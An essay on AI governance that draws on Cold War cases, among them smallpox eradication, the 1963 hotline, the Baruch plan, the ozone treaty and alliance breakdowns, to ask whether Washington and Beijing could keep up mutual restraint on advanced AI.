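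*Smallpox Eradication* describes a campaign that for years had few staff and little money. The organization was spending a fifth or more of its funds on malaria, and the effort to eradicate that disease was going badly. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson recalls that by 1966 the director-general, Marcelino Candau, doubted that anyone could eradicate a disease. The assembly still approved an intensified program, which began in 1967 with support from President Lyndon Johnson. The organization asked for an American director and got Henderson, who says Candau expected the program to fail and wanted an American to take the blame.

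The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in May 1980 the assembly declared the world free of smallpox.

Both governments benefited from eradicating smallpox. The Soviet Union no longer had to fear outbreaks like the one in the winter of 1959–60, when a traveler brought smallpox from India and the authorities vaccinated millions of people in a few weeks. The United States could stop vaccinating its children, a few of whom died from the vaccine every year. Both also gained goodwill in the newly independent countries they were courting. The campaign cost about $300 million over more than a decade, and the world soon saved far more than that on vaccination and quarantine.

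Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, counts this kind of scientific work among the most productive channels the two powers kept open during the Cold War. Cooperation was also easy because nobody was earning money from smallpox, a country that neglected its own vaccination would mainly have harmed itself, and neither side had to give up a weapon.

The smallpox virus could be used as a weapon, and the Soviet Union kept it for that purpose. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that the military stockpiled about 20 tons of it. He said the stockpile was made from a virulent strain that Soviet specialists had brought back from India in 1967, the year the intensified eradication campaign began. In 1971 an outbreak killed three people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and a former Soviet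 deputy health minister later blamed a weapons test on a nearby island. Much of this depends on the memories of a few men, and other experts have doubted some of Alibek's claims. But Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that Moscow had run an illegal biological weapons program.

The program was illegal because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and possession of such weapons. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) calls the convention fundamentally flawed and blames compromises that the great powers made for their own security. The convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Richard Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, but Alibek said he and his colleagues assumed that the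 Americans were still cheating. If so, American restraint did not reassure the Soviet side.

Eradication also made smallpox a more effective weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and each new generation grew up without protection. The Soviet Union helped eradicate the disease while preparing, in the same years, to use it as a weapon. Rival states could likewise do joint research on AI safety while pursuing dangerous AI projects.

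### A hotline and larger arsenals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev sent a long letter from Moscow proposing a way to end the crisis. It took roughly half a day to reach the White House in translation. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his urgent cables by Western Union, whose messenger collected them on a bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Moscow radio, partly because a broadcast was faster than a letter.

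The following June, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line, which opened on August 30, 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Each government could want the line without trusting the other, as long as it believed the other did not want an accidental war.

The first serious use of the hotline came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow that this was their only purpose. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten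 military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

It had no effect on what either side built. The standard estimates of the two stockpiles, rounded to the nearest hundred warheads, are:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, the Cuban missile crisis | 25,500 | 3,300 | 28,800 |
| 1967, the first serious use of the hotline | 31,300 | 8,400 | 39,700 |
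| 1986, near the Soviet peak | 23,300 | 40,200 | 63,500 |

The total more than doubled in 24 years. At their height, the arsenals held the equivalent of several tonnes of TNT for every person on the planet, according to the Global Governance Forum (2024). The hotline did not cause this growth, and it was worth having at any arsenal size because it made an accidental war less likely. But although both governments had faced the same danger in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet government concluded that it had been too weak, and the fright seems to have pushed it toward more weapons. Soon afterward, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviets again.

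The same fright contributed to one act of restraint, the agreement in August 1963 between the two powers and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from those tests was reaching milk and children's teeth in every country, and each side could detect a large explosion above ground from its own territory. They couldn't agree to stop underground tests, partly because these were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow offered no more than three. Both then moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

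The planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the hotline more than the test ban.

### The plans to control the atom

Atomic weapons are a closer parallel to superintelligence than smallpox is, because the danger came from something the rivals wanted to build. According to another chapter from the Global Governance Forum (2024), the UN General Assembly used its first resolution, in January 1946, a few months after Hiroshima, to set up a commission for eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for it.

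That March, a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, worked out how atomic control might function. The committee thought a ban with inspectors would fail, because the same uranium and plants could supply either power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run every dangerous plant itself. If a national government were then found mining uranium, that alone would be a warning, without anyone having to guess its intentions.

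Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Harry Truman chose to present the American plan in June, added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead," a phrase that *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) quotes at its start. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal, under which every state would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. States would arrange controls afterward.

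The two plans differed mainly over who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its atomic work while the Americans still had bombs, which they would give up only once the system was running. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while Soviet scientists worked on the crash program that Stalin had ordered the previous August. The commission endorsed the American approach in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go forward over a Soviet veto, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

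It is doubtful that the American and Soviet governments knew the danger in the sense that the common-enemy hypothesis requires, though the usual lesson is that they knew it and raced anyway. Matthew Rendall, lead author of the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, writes in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but that Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never even to have considered it. Stalin said publicly in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He may have been bluffing, since he was spending enormous sums to get one. Still, the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, enough to ruin several Soviet cities but not to end civilization, so Stalin could reasonably see the American monopoly as a more urgent problem than the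 distant risk of the world ending.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some writers doubt nuclear institutions are a useful model for AI because there is no consensus on AI's risks, whereas Hiroshima produced a unified response. The General Assembly did vote unanimously in January 1946, but states had still not agreed on atomic control by December. A frightening AI incident might not lead to an agreement either, even if governments responded with similar unity.

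1946 was arguably also an unusually bad year to try. The wartime alliance was breaking up, and the United States already had the bomb. Neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence to hand over yet, which makes the first step easier now, though the side that is ahead would still have to give up its lead. Rendall and colleagues think current proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as the plans of 1946.

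### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and every other member of the United Nations eventually did too.

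This was restraint in the full sense, because governments stopped their own companies from making profitable products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and money and technology for poorer countries. Substitutes were not ready in 1987, but DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop them within a few years if regulation created a market. CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, and the company stood to sell the replacements.

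The incentives also differed greatly from those of an arms race. American officials estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost to the United States even if no other country joined in. In the game models' terms, restraint was the better choice whatever the rival did, so Washington didn't need to trust anybody. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive.

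The treaty was also a weak test of cooperation between rivals. The hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, which were allies. Moscow mainly demanded permission to finish factories it had already planned, and it got that. Continued Soviet production of spray cans would not have threatened American security.

Cheating did happen later, but it did little lasting harm. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected, and others traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Scientists can detect such emissions in the air without a country's permission, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace there.

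### Why governments rank the rival first

In his dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why great powers so rarely treat threats to humanity as threats to themselves. He built on securitization theory, the study of how leaders come to treat an issue as a matter of survival that justifies extraordinary measures. A government may do this on behalf of the nation, as with terrorism, or on behalf of all humanity. Scholars call the latter macrosecuritization, and Sears wanted to know why attempts at it keep failing.

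The abstract, reprinted in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names three case studies: atomic control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Sears found that success or failure depended mainly on whether the great powers reached a consensus. In each case, people who described a danger to humanity competed with people who described a danger to the nation. He thought three things helped decide which side won:

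- how stable the distribution of power among states was
- how powerful the domestic groups pressing each view were, and what they stood to gain
- what political leaders themselves believed about the threat

When these favored the national view, fear of "the Other" outweighed fear of the common danger, and governments put their own power first.

The year 1946 fits the dissertation's argument well. The distribution of power was changing fast, the American armed forces had a new weapon they did not want to lose, and neither leader was convinced that atomic energy endangered mankind as a whole. The Biological Weapons Convention fits less well, because the two sides did agree on a treaty. But Washington had come to think that biological weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal, and Moscow signed the treaty and then broke it. The dissertation also covers more successful cases, including the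 ozone hole, in less detail.

The explanation risks being circular. If a historian decides which view prevailed by looking at what governments did, the explanation can never be proved wrong. Avoiding this would require separate evidence of what leaders believed before they decided, such as private papers. Nobody can do that yet for AI, and the outcome is still open.

Sears argued that such failures contradict realist theory, which holds that states put their own survival first. He reasoned that a threat to all humankind is also a threat to every nation, so a state that tolerates one is not behaving as the theory says it should. Katzke and Futerman accept the logic but not the conclusion, because a state may judge that removing a danger to humanity would expose it to a likelier danger of its own. Their example of a 10 percent and a 20 percent risk illustrates this, as does Stalin's position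 in 1946. He could have understood that an atomic war might one day kill everyone and still have thought it more likely that a Soviet Union without the bomb would have to do what Washington told it.

The disagreement affects what people who want restraint should do. If governments race because they have adopted the wrong description of the danger, scientists and campaigners can help by offering a better one. But persuasion will achieve little if governments already understand the danger and race because they fear their rival more. Something must first reduce the threat from the rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman place their hopes in verification. Both explanations apply in part to 1946, but the talks failed over the order of steps, which suggests that a more persuasive case from Baruch would not have been enough to secure agreement.

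### How a danger becomes permanent

Rendall took up Sears's question in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which gives two reasons why the world came to build nuclear weapons and then to live with them. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's future. By the time most of them agreed that it did, armies, alliances and careers depended on it, and it had become hard to get rid of. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

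His other reason is that nuclear weapons probably make major wars rarer, though far worse if one comes. Each generation of leaders enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk to later ones. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, it would be about 8 percent over a president's eight years in office and 63 percent over a century. A president could accept the first risk and leave the rest to his successors. Surveys suggest the public thinks similarly. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war would have a sizable chance of killing them, but few list it among their country's biggest problems. It seems far off, and they feel they can do nothing about it.

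In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov study the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They find that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, in effect treating an emergency as a permanent condition. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* argues that the routine of nuclear deterrence gives states a settled sense of security, which helps explain why they keep relying on deterrence despite the danger.

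Rendall thinks something similar could happen with AI. He borrows an image from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money except the last, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the last. On this view, governments might never face a moment when the danger clearly outweighs the benefit, even if the steps together are a terrible bet.

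Rendall's argument is strongest if the risk stays roughly constant. If the annual chance of nuclear war started at 1 percent but halved every ten years, the total chance would never exceed about 18 percent, however long the weapons lasted. For AI, the risk might fall as researchers learn to control it, or rise as the systems grow more capable. Many people expect the risk to end once someone solves alignment, but Rendall doubts this because alignment may be a long and messy process and a solution might not last.

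### What made restraint easy or hard

| Case | Source of the danger | Benefit given up | Checking required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | The rivals' own weapons programs | The bomb, or the chance to build one | International ownership of mines and plants | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Smallpox, 1958–80 | A virus | None, apart from money and vaccine | Counting cases, with visits by outside experts | Disease eradicated, Soviet weapons program continued |
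| Hotline, 1963 | Misunderstanding between armed rivals | None | Almost none | Faster messages, larger arsenals |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout from the rivals' own tests | Tests above ground, which underground tests could largely replace | Detection from abroad | Kept, while testing continued underground |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The rivals' own laboratories | Weapons that Washington thought it could do without | Access to laboratories, which the treaty did not provide | Large-scale Soviet cheating |
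| Ozone, 1987 | Products of private companies | Profitable gases with substitutes on the way | Trade records and air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |

The danger was shared in all six cases, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed. The benefit given up and the difficulty of checking explain the difference much better. Rivals showed restraint when they could replace what they gave up and could see from outside whether the other side was complying. Restraint failed, or one side cheated, when the banned activity offered a military advantage and the evidence was inside a guarded building.

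AI shares features with several rows of the table. Private companies make it, as they made CFCs, and less dangerous AI could serve as a substitute for many commercial purposes. But a superintelligence could give its owner an advantage at least as great as the bomb's, and a less capable system would not provide that advantage. Verifying compliance would be about as hard as it is for biological weapons if dangerous systems no longer needed enormous data centers.

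Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't a random sample. Smallpox and ozone are famous because cooperation on them worked. If rivals had shared twenty serious dangers and restrained themselves in three, people who knew only about those three would badly overestimate the chances of a fourth success. Hindsight makes this worse, because people remember a success as a response to a common danger and a failure as an episode in a rivalry. Most people think of the atomic bomb as part of the Cold War, for example, although Baruch presented it as a matter of life and death for everyone.

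Scholars who set out to explain failure have the opposite bias. Sears chose cases in which he expected to find failure, and historians may never study restraint that kept a danger from becoming serious. A fairer test would first list the dangers that officials on both sides acknowledged at the time, and only then look at how each one ended. The list would include climate change and many dangers that have never been the subject of a treaty or a book.

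Even that list could include only disasters that left survivors to study them. There has been no nuclear war since the hotline opened, but that could be because the hotline worked well or because the two sides were lucky. Rendall and colleagues warn that the long absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will hold forever.

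## What happened to cooperation after a common enemy receded

In the Cold War cases, rivals made agreements about dangers they still faced. An agreement to hold back in AI would also have to last after one of the governments stopped being afraid. Nobody has tried this with AI, so the closest evidence comes from rivals who joined forces against a human enemy. Washington and Moscow did so against Germany, Washington and Beijing against Moscow, and all three against terrorists after September 2001.

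### The alliance against Germany

Winston Churchill had opposed Soviet communism since the revolution, but he promised Moscow help on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The next year Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty of alliance. The United States sent the Soviets about $11 billion in supplies, including more than 400,000 trucks and jeeps.

The allies kept important secrets from each other. Britain passed on warnings from decoded German messages but disguised their source. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 that neither would tell anyone else about the atomic bomb project without the other's consent, and Stalin learned of it from spies. Suspicion grew as victory approached. In March 1945, American officers met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. Washington kept Soviet representatives out of the talks,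 and Stalin accused his allies of dealing with the enemy behind his back.

Within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, Washington cut off most supplies to the Soviet Union except those for the war against Japan. Two weeks after the surrender, British planners finished a study, at Churchill's request, of a possible war against the Soviet Union. In March 1947, Truman asked Congress for money to protect Greece and Turkey from communist pressure. The Anglo-Soviet treaty of 1942 formally stayed in force until Moscow annulled it in 1955.

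The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* explains that partners who no longer face a common enemy begin to worry about one another. In 1945 the Allies had good reason to, since victory left the Soviet army in Berlin and the United States with the only atomic bombs.

### The alignment against the Soviet Union

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China feared a larger attack. Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971. During Nixon's visit the following February, Kissinger gave a Chinese marshal a classified briefing on Soviet forces. Around 1980, the United States and China opened listening stations in western China to monitor Soviet missile tests, with American equipment and Chinese staff. Later in the 1980s, the United States agreed to modernize the electronics of Chinese fighter planes.

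Neither side gave up a weapon because of this alignment. In 1980 China tested a missile that could reach the United States. Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan, and Beijing never agreed to a formal alliance.

The alignment between the United States and China began to loosen while the Soviet Union still existed. By 1982 Moscow was making friendlier gestures and looked less likely to attack, and the Chinese leadership announced that it would not attach itself to any great power. Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989 to restore normal relations. A few weeks later the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and Washington suspended arms sales and military contacts. In September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter planes to Taiwan. In March 1996 the United States sent aircraft carriers toward Taiwan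 in response to Chinese missile tests.

The massacre makes it hard to know how much of the break came from the fading Soviet threat. But Washington had overlooked worse under Mao, when it needed China more. Trade kept growing after 1991. Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), a reprint of Friedman's column, credits the Nixon–Mao summit with starting to bring China out of its economic isolation. This economic opening outlasted the alignment but did not stop the two countries from becoming military rivals.

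### The campaign against terrorism

Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush after the September 11 attacks in 2001. He offered intelligence and accepted American bases in Central Asia, which Moscow regards as its own neighborhood. China supported the UN resolutions against terrorism and shared intelligence. In 2002 the United States put a Uyghur separatist group on a terrorism list, as China had wanted.

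The United States, Russia and China agreed that terrorism was the enemy but disagreed about who the terrorists were. Moscow wanted its partners to treat Chechen separatists as terrorists, yet in 2004 the United States granted asylum to a Chechen separatist leader. Washington also refused to send the Uyghurs it held at Guantánamo Bay to China. In 2020 it removed a Uyghur group from one of its terrorism lists, saying there was no credible evidence that the group still existed.

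In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Bush announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Russia and China opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2005 they joined Central Asian governments in asking for a deadline for American forces to leave the region. Yet terrorism had not receded. In 2004 militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. Rivals can therefore drift apart while their common enemy is still killing people, if they come to see each other as the greater threat.

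### Why alliances end

The political scientist Stephen Walt (1997), in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, starts from the idea that states form alliances in response to threats. The size of a threat depends on the enemy's power, its distance, its ability to attack and its apparent intentions. An alliance may therefore dissolve because the enemy has weakened or because the allies have changed their minds about what the enemy wants. China's shift in 1982 fits the second explanation.

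Walt adds several other causes. A member may become strong enough to protect itself, or may doubt that its partners would help. Politicians may gain at home by attacking the alliance, and a revolution can bring in leaders who feel no duty to keep old promises. He calls the wartime partnership of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union purely expedient. He argues that a grave threat can override ideological differences for a time, but that these differences soon drive the partners apart once the threat has gone.

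His examples were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't show how often it is right. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, tested similar ideas on 304 written alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. In 180 cases, or 59 percent, the alliance ended early. Members broke 105 of these agreements and replaced the other 75 with new ones that had different main obligations. Leeds and Savun then compared conditions in each later year with those at the time of signing:

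| Change | Increase in the risk of an early end |
|---|---|
| Either member forms a new alliance with an outside state | 226% |
| Either member's share of world power changes by more than 10% | 88% |
| The outside threat to either member falls by more than 30% | 62% |
| Either member's political institutions change substantially | 53% |

The first figure is probably too high, as Leeds and Savun acknowledge, because a state that already plans to leave an alliance may look for a new partner first. The result for falling threat is the least secure. It is statistically significant at the 30 percent cutoff but not at the others they tried, nor for broken agreements alone. The summary of the published version of *Terminating Alliances* lists changes in power, institutions and outside alliances as causes of broken agreements, but not falling threat.

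Threat could still be important. Leeds and Savun could only estimate it roughly, from the power and foreign policies of neighbors and major powers. They also counted alliances that had done their job and expired on schedule as fulfilled, so some of the clearest cases of a vanished enemy don't appear among the early endings. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a lasting danger is enough to hold partners together. A shift in power between them can be just as disruptive as the loss of a common enemy, and AI could cause a large shift.

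### Why NATO outlived the Soviet Union

NATO outlasted its common enemy. The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to deter the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991. Walt expected strains within the alliance to grow and eventually break it up, but by 2024 it had 32 members, up from 16 when he wrote.

Celeste Wallander (2000) argues in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* that an alliance should disappear with the threat it counters if it does nothing else. But an alliance may also build what she calls general assets, such as a shared command, decision-making procedures and compatible equipment. Members can put these to new uses more easily than they could create a new organization. NATO also had specific assets for preventing mistrust among its own members. West Germany, for example, joined in 1955 without a general staff of its own and placed its forces under NATO command.

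NATO discarded much of what it had built specifically to fight the Soviet Union. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the alliance reduced its shorter-range nuclear weapons there by 80 percent. The shared command and procedures survived and later helped NATO run operations in Bosnia and Kosovo. One American official told Wallander that the allies' equipment would not fit together without common standards.

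Her account fits the facts well, but she relied heavily on interviews with American officials who had worked on NATO policy and had reason to think highly of the alliance. She also acknowledges that one surviving alliance can't show why others fail. Walt gives less flattering reasons for NATO's survival. The United States was strong enough to carry much of the cost, and many officials and experts had built their careers on NATO.

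NATO's members were also mostly friends. *Why NATO Endures* argues that members of earlier alliances often feared their partners as much as their enemies, whereas NATO's democracies encourage each other to grow stronger. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with all countries, including Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but Britain and the United States did not treat each other's weapons as a threat, and they resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. Washington saw the Soviet bomb as a threat, and it would not welcome a Chinese superintelligence as a contribution to the common defense.

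West Germany became an ally of its former enemies, but it had lost a war and was under occupation until 1955. China has no comparable reason to put its AI laboratories under a joint command. The three alignments of rivals are therefore better guides than NATO to how an agreement between Washington and Beijing might change over time.

Even these are imperfect guides. As Walt points out, an arms control agreement is not an alliance, because the parties don't promise to defend each other. A state that leaves an agreement not to build superintelligence may start building one, and the other state would need to respond to that much more urgently than to the loss of an ally's help.

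### A danger that only seems to recede

In 1945 everyone could see that Germany had lost, but no comparable event would show governments that AI had stopped being dangerous. They would have to judge that for themselves, and several quite different developments could lead them to relax.

Researchers might announce that they had solved alignment. If they were right, the common enemy would be gone, but each government would still fear a superintelligence that obeyed the other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states with little fear of catastrophe both race. If the announcement were wrong, the states would race just as hard toward a system that nobody could control. The two governments might also disagree about the evidence. A Chinese government that still feared catastrophe would have trouble holding back if it thought the Americans had stopped fearing it.

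Fear could also fade simply because no disaster had happened. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, a race would bring a 20 percent chance of disaster each year, but restraint would keep the chance at 2 percent. After ten quiet years under restraint, the government should lower its estimate that AI is dangerous only from 50 to about 45 percent, because a quiet decade was likely either way. But if officials forget that restraint was keeping the risk down and apply the 20 percent figure, they will lower their estimate to about 10 percent, wrongly treating the agreement's success as evidence that they never needed it.

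When precautions work, people often mistakenly conclude that the danger was never real. Before January 1, 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have misread the new year. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Forgetting why the repairs were necessary did little harm because they were permanent, but restraint in AI would have to continue every year.

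The missile defense treaty is a closer parallel. Washington and Moscow accepted its limits in 1972 partly because they feared that defenses would drive each side to build more missiles. When Bush withdrew, he argued that the treaty belonged to an era of hostility that had ended. Russia responded in 2002 by abandoning another treaty, START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. The danger had seemed to recede, but both countries still had the laboratories and engineers to resume the arms race.

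In AI, the ability to race would probably grow during a pause. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every year as methods improved, a project that needed 100,000 chips when an agreement began would need only about 3,000 after five years. Cheating would then become easier to hide while governments were growing less afraid.

### Whether inspectors and habits can outlast fear

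Supporters of an agreement can reply that its institutions would keep it in force through such a period, because inspections would continue and officials who had worked together for years would be reluctant to stop. The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, supports this reply. The agency survived the Cold War and gained wider powers in the 1990s, after its inspectors had missed a secret nuclear program in Iraq. But most of its inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not limit American, Russian or Chinese arsenals. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

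Inspections can also end because they seem to have succeeded. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for thirteen years of inspections, which ended in 2001, long after the two sides had destroyed the missiles. The ban continued. The United States said Russia began testing a prohibited missile later that decade, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. More years of inspections might not have saved the treaty, but they could have made the dispute easier to settle.

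Habits of contact between states last longer than alignments, but they may lose their value. In March 2024, American officials warned Russia that extremists might attack a public gathering in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. The United States and Russia still had a channel for warnings after their 2001 partnership ended, but they no longer had the trust that would have made this one useful. Washington and Beijing could have the same trouble with warnings about AI.

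Walt warns that meetings and joint statements can make an alliance look healthy after its members have lost their reason for it, and he compares this to Dorian Gray, who stays young while his portrait ages. Leeds and Savun expected close military coordination in peacetime to make states less likely to break their agreements, but found the opposite. The risk of a broken agreement roughly doubled with each step up their three-level scale of coordination. They have no clear explanation, though states may have insisted on close coordination when they already distrusted each other. Still, the result counts against assuming that frequent contact will preserve an agreement.

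Wallander's theory offers more hope that institutions will survive than that restraint will. An AI inspectorate that could also investigate accidents and test models for help with biological weapons would have general assets, and governments might well keep it. But NATO survived by giving up much of what it had built for the original threat. Governments could likewise keep the AI inspectors and the annual conference but drop the limit on building more powerful systems.

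Leeds and Savun found that members were 62 percent less likely to break alliances that also covered nonmilitary matters such as trade, though they recognize that this may partly be because friendlier states sign broader agreements. Adding other benefits might also help an AI agreement last. If access to advanced chips depended on respecting the limit, a government that had stopped fearing AI would still lose something by leaving.

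Inspections could also reduce what a government expects to gain by quitting. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government is tempted to race by the chance to pull ahead while its rival stands still. If inspectors could detect a new project early enough for the rival to catch up, that chance would disappear, and restraint would remain the better choice even for governments that no longer feared AI. But a government that expected to win an open race might still prefer racing to mutual restraint, however good the inspections were.

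## Whose AI governments and companies call dangerous

After 2001 the United States, Russia and China all called terrorism their enemy but could not agree on who the terrorists were. Washington and Beijing have a similar problem with AI. An official who calls AI dangerous may be thinking of a system that escapes human control, the rival's AI, criminals and terrorists who use AI, or the consequences of falling behind. The common-enemy hypothesis depends on both governments fearing the uncontrolled system, whoever builds it.

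### What American leaders warn about

The Trump administration mostly warns about falling behind. It put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race," as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The administration also called for research on controlling AI, arguing that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict.

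When a reporter asked Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the industry should slow down, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen" (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Later that month he told the United Nations, "We reject the globalist scheme to control AI" (Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*). After Xi's visit to Washington, he ruled out sharing American AI with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

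At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but admitted that it had "some bad elements," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same speech, he promised to stop any regulation that would control or stifle it.

Bessent comes closest to describing AI itself as the danger. He told a New York audience that month that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But after the Shenzhen summit he said Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

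The official reasons for those restrictions concern what China would do with AI. When the Commerce Department introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, it cited Chinese military modernization and human rights abuses. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) similarly describes the stated purpose as keeping chips with civilian uses out of military hands. Both reasons assume that Chinese AI will do what Beijing wants. Washington does not always act on these reasons. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' dismay when the administration let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China the same summer it published its plan for winning the AI race.

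Some American technology leaders go further than the government. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Amodei fears both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead, so readers in Beijing can take his writing as a warning about either one, depending on what they expect.

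### What Chinese leaders warn about

Chinese diplomats usually describe AI as dangerous without saying whose AI they mean. In June 2026, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning called AI "a new challenge that humanity needs to face together" and said it should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Xi said at the White House in September that AI must remain "always under human control" (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). A year earlier, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had also called for human control of AI at the UN Security Council and warned about terrorists and transnational criminals, as CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports. Ma also opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" in the speech, which was probably a criticism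 of Washington.

Xi's proposals for global governance are largely about access to AI. In Shanghai in July 2026 he warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices," and he offered developing countries help and open-source technology. This is also a warning about falling behind, made on behalf of poorer countries. Open-source release fits badly with restraint, because a developer can't take back a powerful model after publishing it.

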